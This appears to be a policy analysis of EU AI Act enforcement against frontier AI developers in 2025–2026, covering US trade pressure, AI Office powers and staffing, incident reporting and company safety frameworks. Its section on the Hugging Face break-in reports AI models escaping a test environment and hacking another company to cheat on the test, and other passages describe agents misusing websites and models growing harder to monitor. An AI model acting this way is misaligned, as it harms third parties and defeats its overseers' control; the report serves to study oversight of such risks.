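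The tariff threats of the following months had other targets. In August 2025, a few days after the EU and the US published a joint statement on their trade deal, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes, digital services laws or digital market rules. In September, when the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising, he threatened a trade investigation under Section 301, the US law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In December, the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US trade office then threatened to restrict European service companies and listed Mistral among the possible targets.

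Mistral's place on that list shows that retaliation over one digital law can hit a company with a stake in another. A government that wants to protect its AI developer from American restrictions may prefer a less active AI Office, even if the US government never mentions the AI Act. Still, none of these threats led the EU to amend the duties on frontier models.

Later that December, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen digital policy. The other four ran organizations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. American officials presented the bans as a response to censorship and called Breton the mastermind of the Digital Services Act. Breton had also been the commissioner in charge when the EU negotiated the AI Act, but officials did not give that as a reason. The EU did not change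 its policy on frontier AI in response. The bans may still have affected people in this field, since a researcher who needs to visit San Francisco or Washington every few months has more to lose from a visa ban than a retired politician.

The US government had another reason to leave the rules for general-purpose models alone at first. Nearly everything it attacked had already cost American companies money or was about to, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. The lack of a trade threat over them in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that one won't come. The first large fine on an American developer would be a much better test, and fear of the US response could make the Commission more cautious about enforcement.

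By late 2026 the dispute had moved from particular EU laws to who should lead on AI internationally. On 12 November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that European governments were reluctant to go along with Trump's plans for an American-led AI alliance. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, at talks in Shenzhen a week later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. Neither event concerned or changed the text of the AI Act.

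European politics and missing standards seem to explain the losses on the AI Act better than American threats do. The Swedish and Czech governments would have welcomed the high-risk delay under any US president. American pressure probably made European leaders more receptive to arguments they were already hearing at home, though this effect is hard to measure. On frontier AI, the weakening of the Code in spring 2025 is the most likely concession to that pressure, but the companies also had direct input into the Code.

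### The renewed push for a global pact

European politicians now talk more about international rules for AI than about adding to the AI Act. In the October debate, Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty", modeled on arms control and including the US and China. It would build on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments that the G7 countries launched in 2023. Earlier that month, Parliament's committee on constitutional affairs had backed an AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who had led the work on the Omnibus with Kokalari, said Europe had to start talking to people it disagreed with. Kokalari replied that a continent that wants to shape global rules must also lead in developing AI.

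The safety groups have moved in the same direction. In a November 2026 open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed. The request is new and doesn't involve amending EU law. It also suits the skills of people who have spent years on the AI Act, because an international agreement needs definitions, thresholds and ways to check compliance, which the EU has already had to write.

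The US midterm elections gave the idea some momentum. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) noted that this gives Europeans more potential partners on technology regulation. Later in November, as Uuk's newsletter recounted, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact. Officials in Brussels hoped that a weakened Trump and a voter backlash against technology companies would make agreement more likely. Voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centers had contributed to the Democratic victory. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opening for talks with Congress but expected them to take time. Virkkunen said the EU was also pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents such as rogue OpenAI agents' hack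 of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, often cross borders and will probably happen again.

Congress can't make an agreement with the EU on its own. The president negotiates for the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Trump could veto a domestic law that imitated European rules. He made his comments in Shenzhen after losing the midterms, so the defeat had evidently not changed his mind. Congress can still hold hearings, attach conditions to spending and prepare bills for a later president, and the US government's turn towards testing models in 2026 gives the two sides something to discuss. But for now, the EU is seeking an agreement with a president who spent 2025 threatening it over its digital laws.

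## Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had legal power over the companies behind the most capable models for four months and has mostly used it to seek information. It sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August 2026. In the autumn it pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organizations' computers. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had formally evaluated a model, ordered a developer to change anything or fined anyone.

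### The powers and how long they take

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider complies | The Commission sets a deadline in each request |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information it has is insufficient, or after the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk | The Commission sets a deadline for giving access, but none applies to the evaluation |
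| Order measures, including a market restriction or recall (Article 93) | When a provider breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk | None |
| Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to cooperate | The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

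A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explained.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating a model. It lets the Commission demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and any other access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do. This is useful because a company that can see the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

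Article 93 makes evaluations more important than they appear in the table. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can restrict or recall a model whenever this is "necessary and appropriate", but it would struggle to defend a recall in court without test results. Both powers are formally requests, but a provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

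A provider can also offer to fix a problem, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition cases, in which companies often agree to change their behavior without a formal finding that they broke the law.

For a company the size of Alphabet, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gave a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the 3% ceiling to them too.

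No rule requires the Commission to finish a case quickly. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each new investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court doesn't count toward either limit.

The Digital Services Act suggests roughly how long a first fine might take. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and fined it in December 2025, 28 months after the duties began. At the same pace, the first fine on a frontier developer would come around December 2028. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and had given an EU agency access to GPT-6 Astra by September, so a fine in 2028 would probably concern a model that few people still used.

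The Commission can act faster if a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It can then order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens a case and with only initial evidence of a breach.

### What the AI Office has asked

Press accounts give different but compatible dates for the first requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says they went out on 24 August. Two days later, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date, 1 September, is when the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

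*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's account shows that this figure refers to the questions about copyright, which went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. Virkkunen said only that "some" developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, without naming them or saying how many there were.

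In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These topics closely match the duties in Article 55 and the Code of Practice that safety groups had lobbied for.

Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't sent every provider a request because it already had a very close dialogue with some of them. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave a similar account in September. Cornelißen (2026) concluded in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests had gone mainly to companies outside this informal exchange, and noted that the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

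This is consistent with the European Commission's stated approach, which is to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers when those fall short. The Commission has also promised to place more trust in companies that sign the Code. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but the companies with the most capable models also talk to the AI Office most. Formal scrutiny may therefore have started with companies whose models matter less for catastrophic risk.

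The Commission's tone hardened over the autumn. On 11 September, Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed that report and Virkkunen's remarks at a summit in Dublin. She listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as the subjects of the requests. The August questions covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing those rather than a new set.

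In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

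That last question concerns a weak point in current safety practice. Developers often watch for misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this gives little practical protection. Someone who examines one record may spot the problem, but a company has to flag it in time across millions of records.

The closest thing to an evaluation so far is the testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was conducting in September. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model in the spring, before the AI Office could compel companies to provide access. There is no indication that either test is based on a formal decision under Article 92. The results could still inform the AI Office, but a company that volunteers access can usually decide how much to give.

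### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Two of the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the models stole no customer data, and both companies have since strengthened their safeguards.

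Hugging Face itself found the intrusion. DW reported that Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue had suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was sophisticated. OpenAI then confirmed that its models were responsible.

Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company's blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). His complaint may be fair on behalf of Parliament and the public, but it seems to be wrong about the Commission. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also states that OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office.

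Article 55's duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, and the Code, which OpenAI had signed, gave providers five days to report cybersecurity breaches. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone until 2 August. A late report in July would have broken the law without exposing OpenAI to an immediate penalty, and the Commission would probably have trouble punishing the delay retroactively.

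Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they reach the market, and Küsters thinks this exemption probably covers the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

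The disagreement arises partly because the two models had different legal statuses. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The other model, which OpenAI said was chiefly responsible, was an internal research model that the company had never released.

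The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan a real-world test, but its models attacked a real company. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes. Lawmakers and legal experts have discussed changing the Act to cover the testing phase.

The reporting duty seems fairly clear for Sol, but OpenAI has a decent argument that the Act didn't apply to the research model. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because developers' most capable models are often unreleased, and an accident can easily happen before anyone has decided to sell the model.

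Another case shows how much discretion companies have over reporting incidents. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. The law doesn't specify exactly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the requirement narrowly.

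In the other case, OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported this either, but the Commission had told Reuters on 7 September that it had received a report. The Commission's confirmation is probably the better evidence, but Regnier refused to say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent it promptly or only after the story came out.

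The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, such as a security breach or an injury. No deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in a way nobody intended but causes no measurable damage. People worried about loss of control would want to hear about such cases early, because they are warnings before the damage happens.

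### Staff and expertise

Virkkunen told a member of Parliament in a reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The two counts may differ in date or in whom they include, but by either count, the EU has roughly 40 people to check the world's most advanced AI.

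If about ten companies have models with systemic risk, that is four people per company, including managers. Those four have to read the company's safety documents, follow up on incidents, prepare evaluations and keep up with a new model every few months. The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise.

The Office has struggled to hire, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described in autumn 2025. Recent postings offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year with low taxes, which is good pay in most European professions, but leading AI companies pay some technical staff over a million dollars. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff also have to be EU citizens, and the Commission tries to balance nationalities.

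The UK's AI Security Institute has had an easier time hiring. In August 2025 it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles, and it could hire people of nearly any nationality for many of those roles. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. But the institute doesn't enforce a law like the AI Act, so it can concentrate on studying models.

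Some of this has since improved. The European Commission announced in August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. He will help test and evaluate models. Applications for the post had closed about 20 months earlier, in December 2024.

Outside experts can make up for part of the shortage. The Commission can appoint them to evaluate a model, and it can choose members of the Scientific Panel without a further competition. But it has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This safeguard is necessary, but it reduces the already small number of available experts, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

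Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. Pour Demain lobbies for stronger enforcement and Voss helped write the law, so neither was likely to suggest a low number. But even half of Voss's figure would be more than twice the size of the current safety unit.

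The safety groups' fellowships and training programs may have become more useful than their position papers, at least when they train EU citizens willing to accept a Commission salary. Ten more capable engineers would enlarge the safety unit by about a quarter, while more lobbying would mostly repeat requests that the Commission has already heard. Some people with links to the safety groups already work there.

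### When companies report on themselves

The AI Act relies heavily on what companies declare. A developer calculates its own training compute, tests its own model, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. As the European DIGITAL SME Alliance observed, nearly everything the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in came from the company responsible for it.

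The Commission can fine a company for giving misleading information, but this deters only companies that expect the Commission to find out. Suppose that reporting a problem honestly would delay a release and cost the company *c*. If it hides the problem, it faces a fine *F* with probability *q*. Considering money alone, hiding the problem pays when

*c* > *q* × *F*.

For example, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If a delay would cost it €120 million, hiding the problem saves money on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 20%. These numbers are invented, and a real company would also worry about lawsuits, its reputation and employees who talk to journalists. But because the law caps the fine, *F*, the AI Office can strengthen the incentive not to hide problems mainly by raising *q*, its chance of finding out.

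In August the Commission opened a secure channel through which people working with AI providers can report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. A reporting channel can make up for some of the whistleblower protection that the drafters removed from the Code, though someone who uses it can still lose their job. The Commission also published a template for incident reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission made clear that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make company lawyers a little less wary of honest reporting.

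The AI Office could learn more by checking directly. With full access to a model, it could repeat a developer's tests and compare the results. Checking how much computing power a company used is harder, because the evidence is in its data center records, not in the final model.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made such checks a main request of their November open letter because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests for information by using its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

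The groups argued that systemic risk had changed sharply during 2026. They said the latest models, led by Mythos, had gained dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that AI agents outside human control had attacked European computer systems. They also argued that stricter enforcement and verification would benefit European companies, presumably to persuade leaders who care more about competitiveness than about losing control of AI. This argument is plausible for a bank or hospital that depends on American models, but less so for Mistral, which would also face the checks.

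### Early supervision or letters without consequences

Four months is a short time in EU enforcement, and the record so far is compatible with serious supervision. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after it gained the power to send them. It asked specific questions, and followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic when their first disclosures didn't satisfy it. Christoph argued in May that prompt requests would show companies that the Commission took the law seriously. The early Digital Services Act cases produced no fines in their first year either, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take compliance more seriously.

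The same record also fits a regulator that only writes letters. The Commission talked about recalls in September but has taken no public step toward one. In November, about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. It won't say which companies it asked about safety, so outsiders can't check whether they answered. If the Commission fears American retaliation, it also has a reason to keep asking questions, because the US is unlikely to impose tariffs over a questionnaire.

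Some evidence can separate these readings much better than the rest. Suppose they start out equally likely, and consider what the Commission might do by August 2027, a year after it gained its powers. A regulator that means business has, say, a 60% chance of announcing a formal evaluation of a leading model or a binding order by then, and a timid one 10%. If the announcement comes, the probability that the supervision is real rises to

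0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

If it doesn't come, the probability falls to about 0.31.

Either kind of regulator would be unlikely to issue a fine within that year, with a probability of perhaps 5% for a serious one and 1% for a timid one. If these guesses are right, the absence of a fine lowers the probability of real supervision only from 50% to 49%. The absence of fines in 2026 or 2027 is therefore very weak evidence that supervision isn't real.

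The most informative event would be a formal evaluation of a leading American model that led, through an order or a binding commitment, to a change its developer had resisted. A voluntary test would reveal less because the company could have stopped cooperating at any time. The Commission's response to OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the November questions may provide evidence sooner. If the answers are vague and the Commission only sends another letter, the skeptical reading will look considerably more plausible.

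## Whether frontier developers changed what they do worldwide

Companies can change their conduct before anyone fines them, and frontier developers had a year to prepare for enforcement. If EU policy work succeeded, there should be signs of it in how they test, secure and release their models, both in Europe and elsewhere. There are some signs, but most are changes to paperwork, and a Californian law explains many of those at least as well as EU rules do.

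### Who signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, IBM, the Canadian developer Cohere, the German firms Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, and several much smaller companies. Most of the 21 have probably never trained a model near the systemic-risk threshold, so the Safety and Security chapter matters to only a handful of them. No Chinese developer has signed. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, so the list has since become shorter.

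Signatories get a seat on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But under the Code's own terms, which Zacherl reproduces in an online edition, following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company complies with the Act.

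Because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Safety groups can take some comfort that xAI accepted the chapter they cared about, but this may also mean that the chapter demanded little beyond what xAI was already willing to do.

PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* reported that Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties. The refusal has had no visible consequences so far. The Commission has announced no measure against Meta, though the company may face more questions about how it meets its duties. Meta still had its own safety framework, and the version current in late 2025 was dated four days after the Code came out. Meta's experience is decent evidence against the US government's accusation that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

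### Safety policies before the Code

The Code requires a developer to have a safety framework, a written policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, almost two years before the Code was finished. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy.

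The existence of these policies is therefore poor evidence of a Brussels effect. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it described the required frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The Code made an existing practice compulsory for developers whose models carry systemic risk. The public results have been uneven. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral among the companies that made the Seoul promise but hadn't published a framework. Mistral also signed the Code, which requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office, so it may have one that outsiders can't see.

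*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the best picture of these policies in the Code's early period. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

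The gaps were largest for the risks that are hardest to manage. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. The frameworks were often unclear about who could veto a release, and seven of the twelve gave internal auditors no role.

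These scores need some caution because the researchers worked at SaferAI, which lobbies for stricter rules, and they assessed what companies had written, not what they did. Cohere's last place also doesn't prove that its signature on the Code was worthless, since the company may have no model with systemic risk. But the results show how much room the Code had to improve on company practice. They also show that companies sometimes weakened their frameworks without explaining why, which is an argument for having a regulator.

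### What companies wrote for the regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI have since written a second framework to comply with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Google kept a single document and updated it in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, tentatively welcomed the single document because the author saw no need for separate compliance documents.

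Anthropic's immediate reason was a California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. By then the EU duties had applied for more than four months.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. Because SB 53 and the Code differ in places, some details in the document can be traced to one or the other.

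The clearest sign of EU influence is that developers' frameworks cover harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort people's behavior on a large scale, for example in an election. Every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess this risk and three others, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. OpenAI's framework covers it. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's summary of Anthropic's framework mentioned cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic said the same framework also covered harmful manipulation. Google added the risk in September 2025, a few weeks after its EU duties began, although Google DeepMind (2025) attributed that update to work with experts and lessons from earlier versions.

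Three leading developers therefore now list manipulation, a risk that EU rules require them to cover and Californian rules don't. The practical change is smaller than these listings suggest. OpenAI has three tiers of danger for each of its other risks, with examples of what a model in each tier could do, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

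OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need an update. This promise covers only models subject to the AI Act, and it includes the Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer". If OpenAI sells the same model in the United States and the EU, a problem found in such a review could lead to a fix for users in both places, even if OpenAI hasn't chosen to apply the EU rules in the United States.

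Other parts of the framework show how easily a company can split its legal responsibilities by region. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". An American company in the group is responsible for complying with SB 53, so different people are responsible for what may be the same model.

The framework also draws on California's SB 53. It uses that law's figures, counting a risk as systemic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It defines loss of control partly through crimes such as extortion or theft, in wording close to the law's. It also covers some risks from models that OpenAI uses only internally. The EU rules are less clear about such models, as the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in showed.

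OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) said the company had strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". Most of its examples were older or had other causes, including a risk policy from 2023 and work with British and American testers. OpenAI also had good reason to sound cooperative, because it published the document two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to fine the company.

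### Whether the new frameworks change decisions

A framework matters for safety if it can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the Code with company policies, says the Code requires companies to base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Under a similar rule in OpenAI's framework, the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has added enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is too high, using what it calls a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

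Google's updated framework sets out five steps that end in a decision on whether to accept the risk. The GovAI analysis found that this makes it easier to see how Google meets its legal obligations. Google also added a lower set of warning thresholds and promised stronger protection against theft by insiders and well-funded criminals. But the framework doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

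Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that access to documents and models won't solve this by itself. Developers still choose what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are choices. Martino Lena proposed a public classification of such decisions to make them visible without telling companies how to decide. This seems useful, but it would only help if the AI Office then questioned the bad decisions.

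The Commission is still working out what some of the Code means. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, analyzes the commitment to make particular people responsible for risk. It covers four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. Stelling and colleagues had found that most companies had no dedicated executive for risk, so a strict reading of this commitment could change how developers are run, but developers could also just give the four titles to existing staff.

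Outside testing has changed less than the safety groups hoped. The Code requires independent evaluation, but OpenAI says in the public summary of its framework only that it "may" ask outside experts for input. The full version could be firmer. Google will involve outsiders "as needed". Anthropic names the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR among its outside testers, and OpenAI also works with the first two. None of these relationships depends on EU law.

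There is no clear public case of a developer withholding a frontier model from Europe because of the systemic-risk duties. The main argument over European access in 2026 concerned Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, but EU law wasn't the obstacle in that case. Anthropic offered an early version to selected partners for defensive work, and later to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic's EU Hearing Exposes a New AI Risk*, the larger issue when Members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic in July was that a foreign government could cut off Europe's access to such models.

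Developers have stayed in Europe, which slightly strengthens the case for investing in EU policy work, since a developer that left would escape the rules altogether. But they may have stayed partly because complying has been easy.

### What the EU adds to California's law

The main rival explanation for the new frameworks is SB 53, a law in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, but its influence is harder to see because OpenAI's framework names only the Californian and EU rules among the "various" laws it is designed to meet.

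| Duty | AI Act and Code | SB 53, as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company sends it to the AI Office | Company publishes it and must cover internal use of its models |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days for the harms with set deadlines | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Outside evaluation | Required for new models with systemic risk, with exemptions | Not required, but the company must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
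| Regulator's access | Documents, source code and the model itself | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU clearly adds the most on fines and on access to models. A Californian court would have to find hundreds of violations to match the largest fine the Commission could impose on a big developer. A $1 million fine would hurt a company that earns billions mostly by damaging its reputation. Stelling and colleagues also noted that it was legally unclear when a company would be violating its own framework under SB 53.

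California's law does more than the EU's to make companies' frameworks public. Journalists, researchers and competitors can read a published framework and complain when a company ignores it, whereas a document sent to the AI Office helps only if officials there have time to study it. The Californian law also deals more directly with unreleased models.

If the EU had never passed the AI Act, SB 53 would still have required OpenAI and Anthropic to have public frameworks and a way to report incidents. But they would not face a regulator that can demand the model, test it and impose a fine large enough to matter. The Commission has barely used those powers, so for now the extra protection from EU law consists mainly of a longer list of risks, some additional reporting and the possibility of serious enforcement.

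Both companies were still treating SB 53 as binding in mid-2026. Congress could override the state laws, which would make the EU rules more important if nothing equally strict replaced them. Captain Compliance (2026) reported that in June two House members, one from each party, released a draft federal law on frontier AI with safety and transparency duties. The draft isn't binding, but it gives companies another reason to build compliance teams. In the US, testing by CAISI also influences what developers do before release.

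### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contains no such promise. The EU rules might have prevented this decision if they strongly constrained frontier developers.

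Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the best-resourced state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Governments had also turned toward competitiveness, so Anthropic couldn't count on them to hold its rivals to the same standard. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* recounted that one executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

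EU law almost certainly didn't prompt the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He would therefore have started around early 2025, when the Code was still a draft.

EU law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its public promise to pause, and a company can do so and still comply with the Code. The promise was part of a voluntary policy, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents. The Code still bars Anthropic from going ahead with a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, but Anthropic judges that by its own criteria.

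The law does seem to have preserved some practices, though. Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks and drops references to cyber operations. Anthropic's compliance framework still covers all three. The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months, with much the same information as reports under SB 53 and the Code. In both cases California deserves at least as much credit as Brussels, since SB 53 also covers radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

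Williams and Freund were less alarmed than many others that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, because they had doubted it would keep that promise. The old policy also let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without similar safeguards. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

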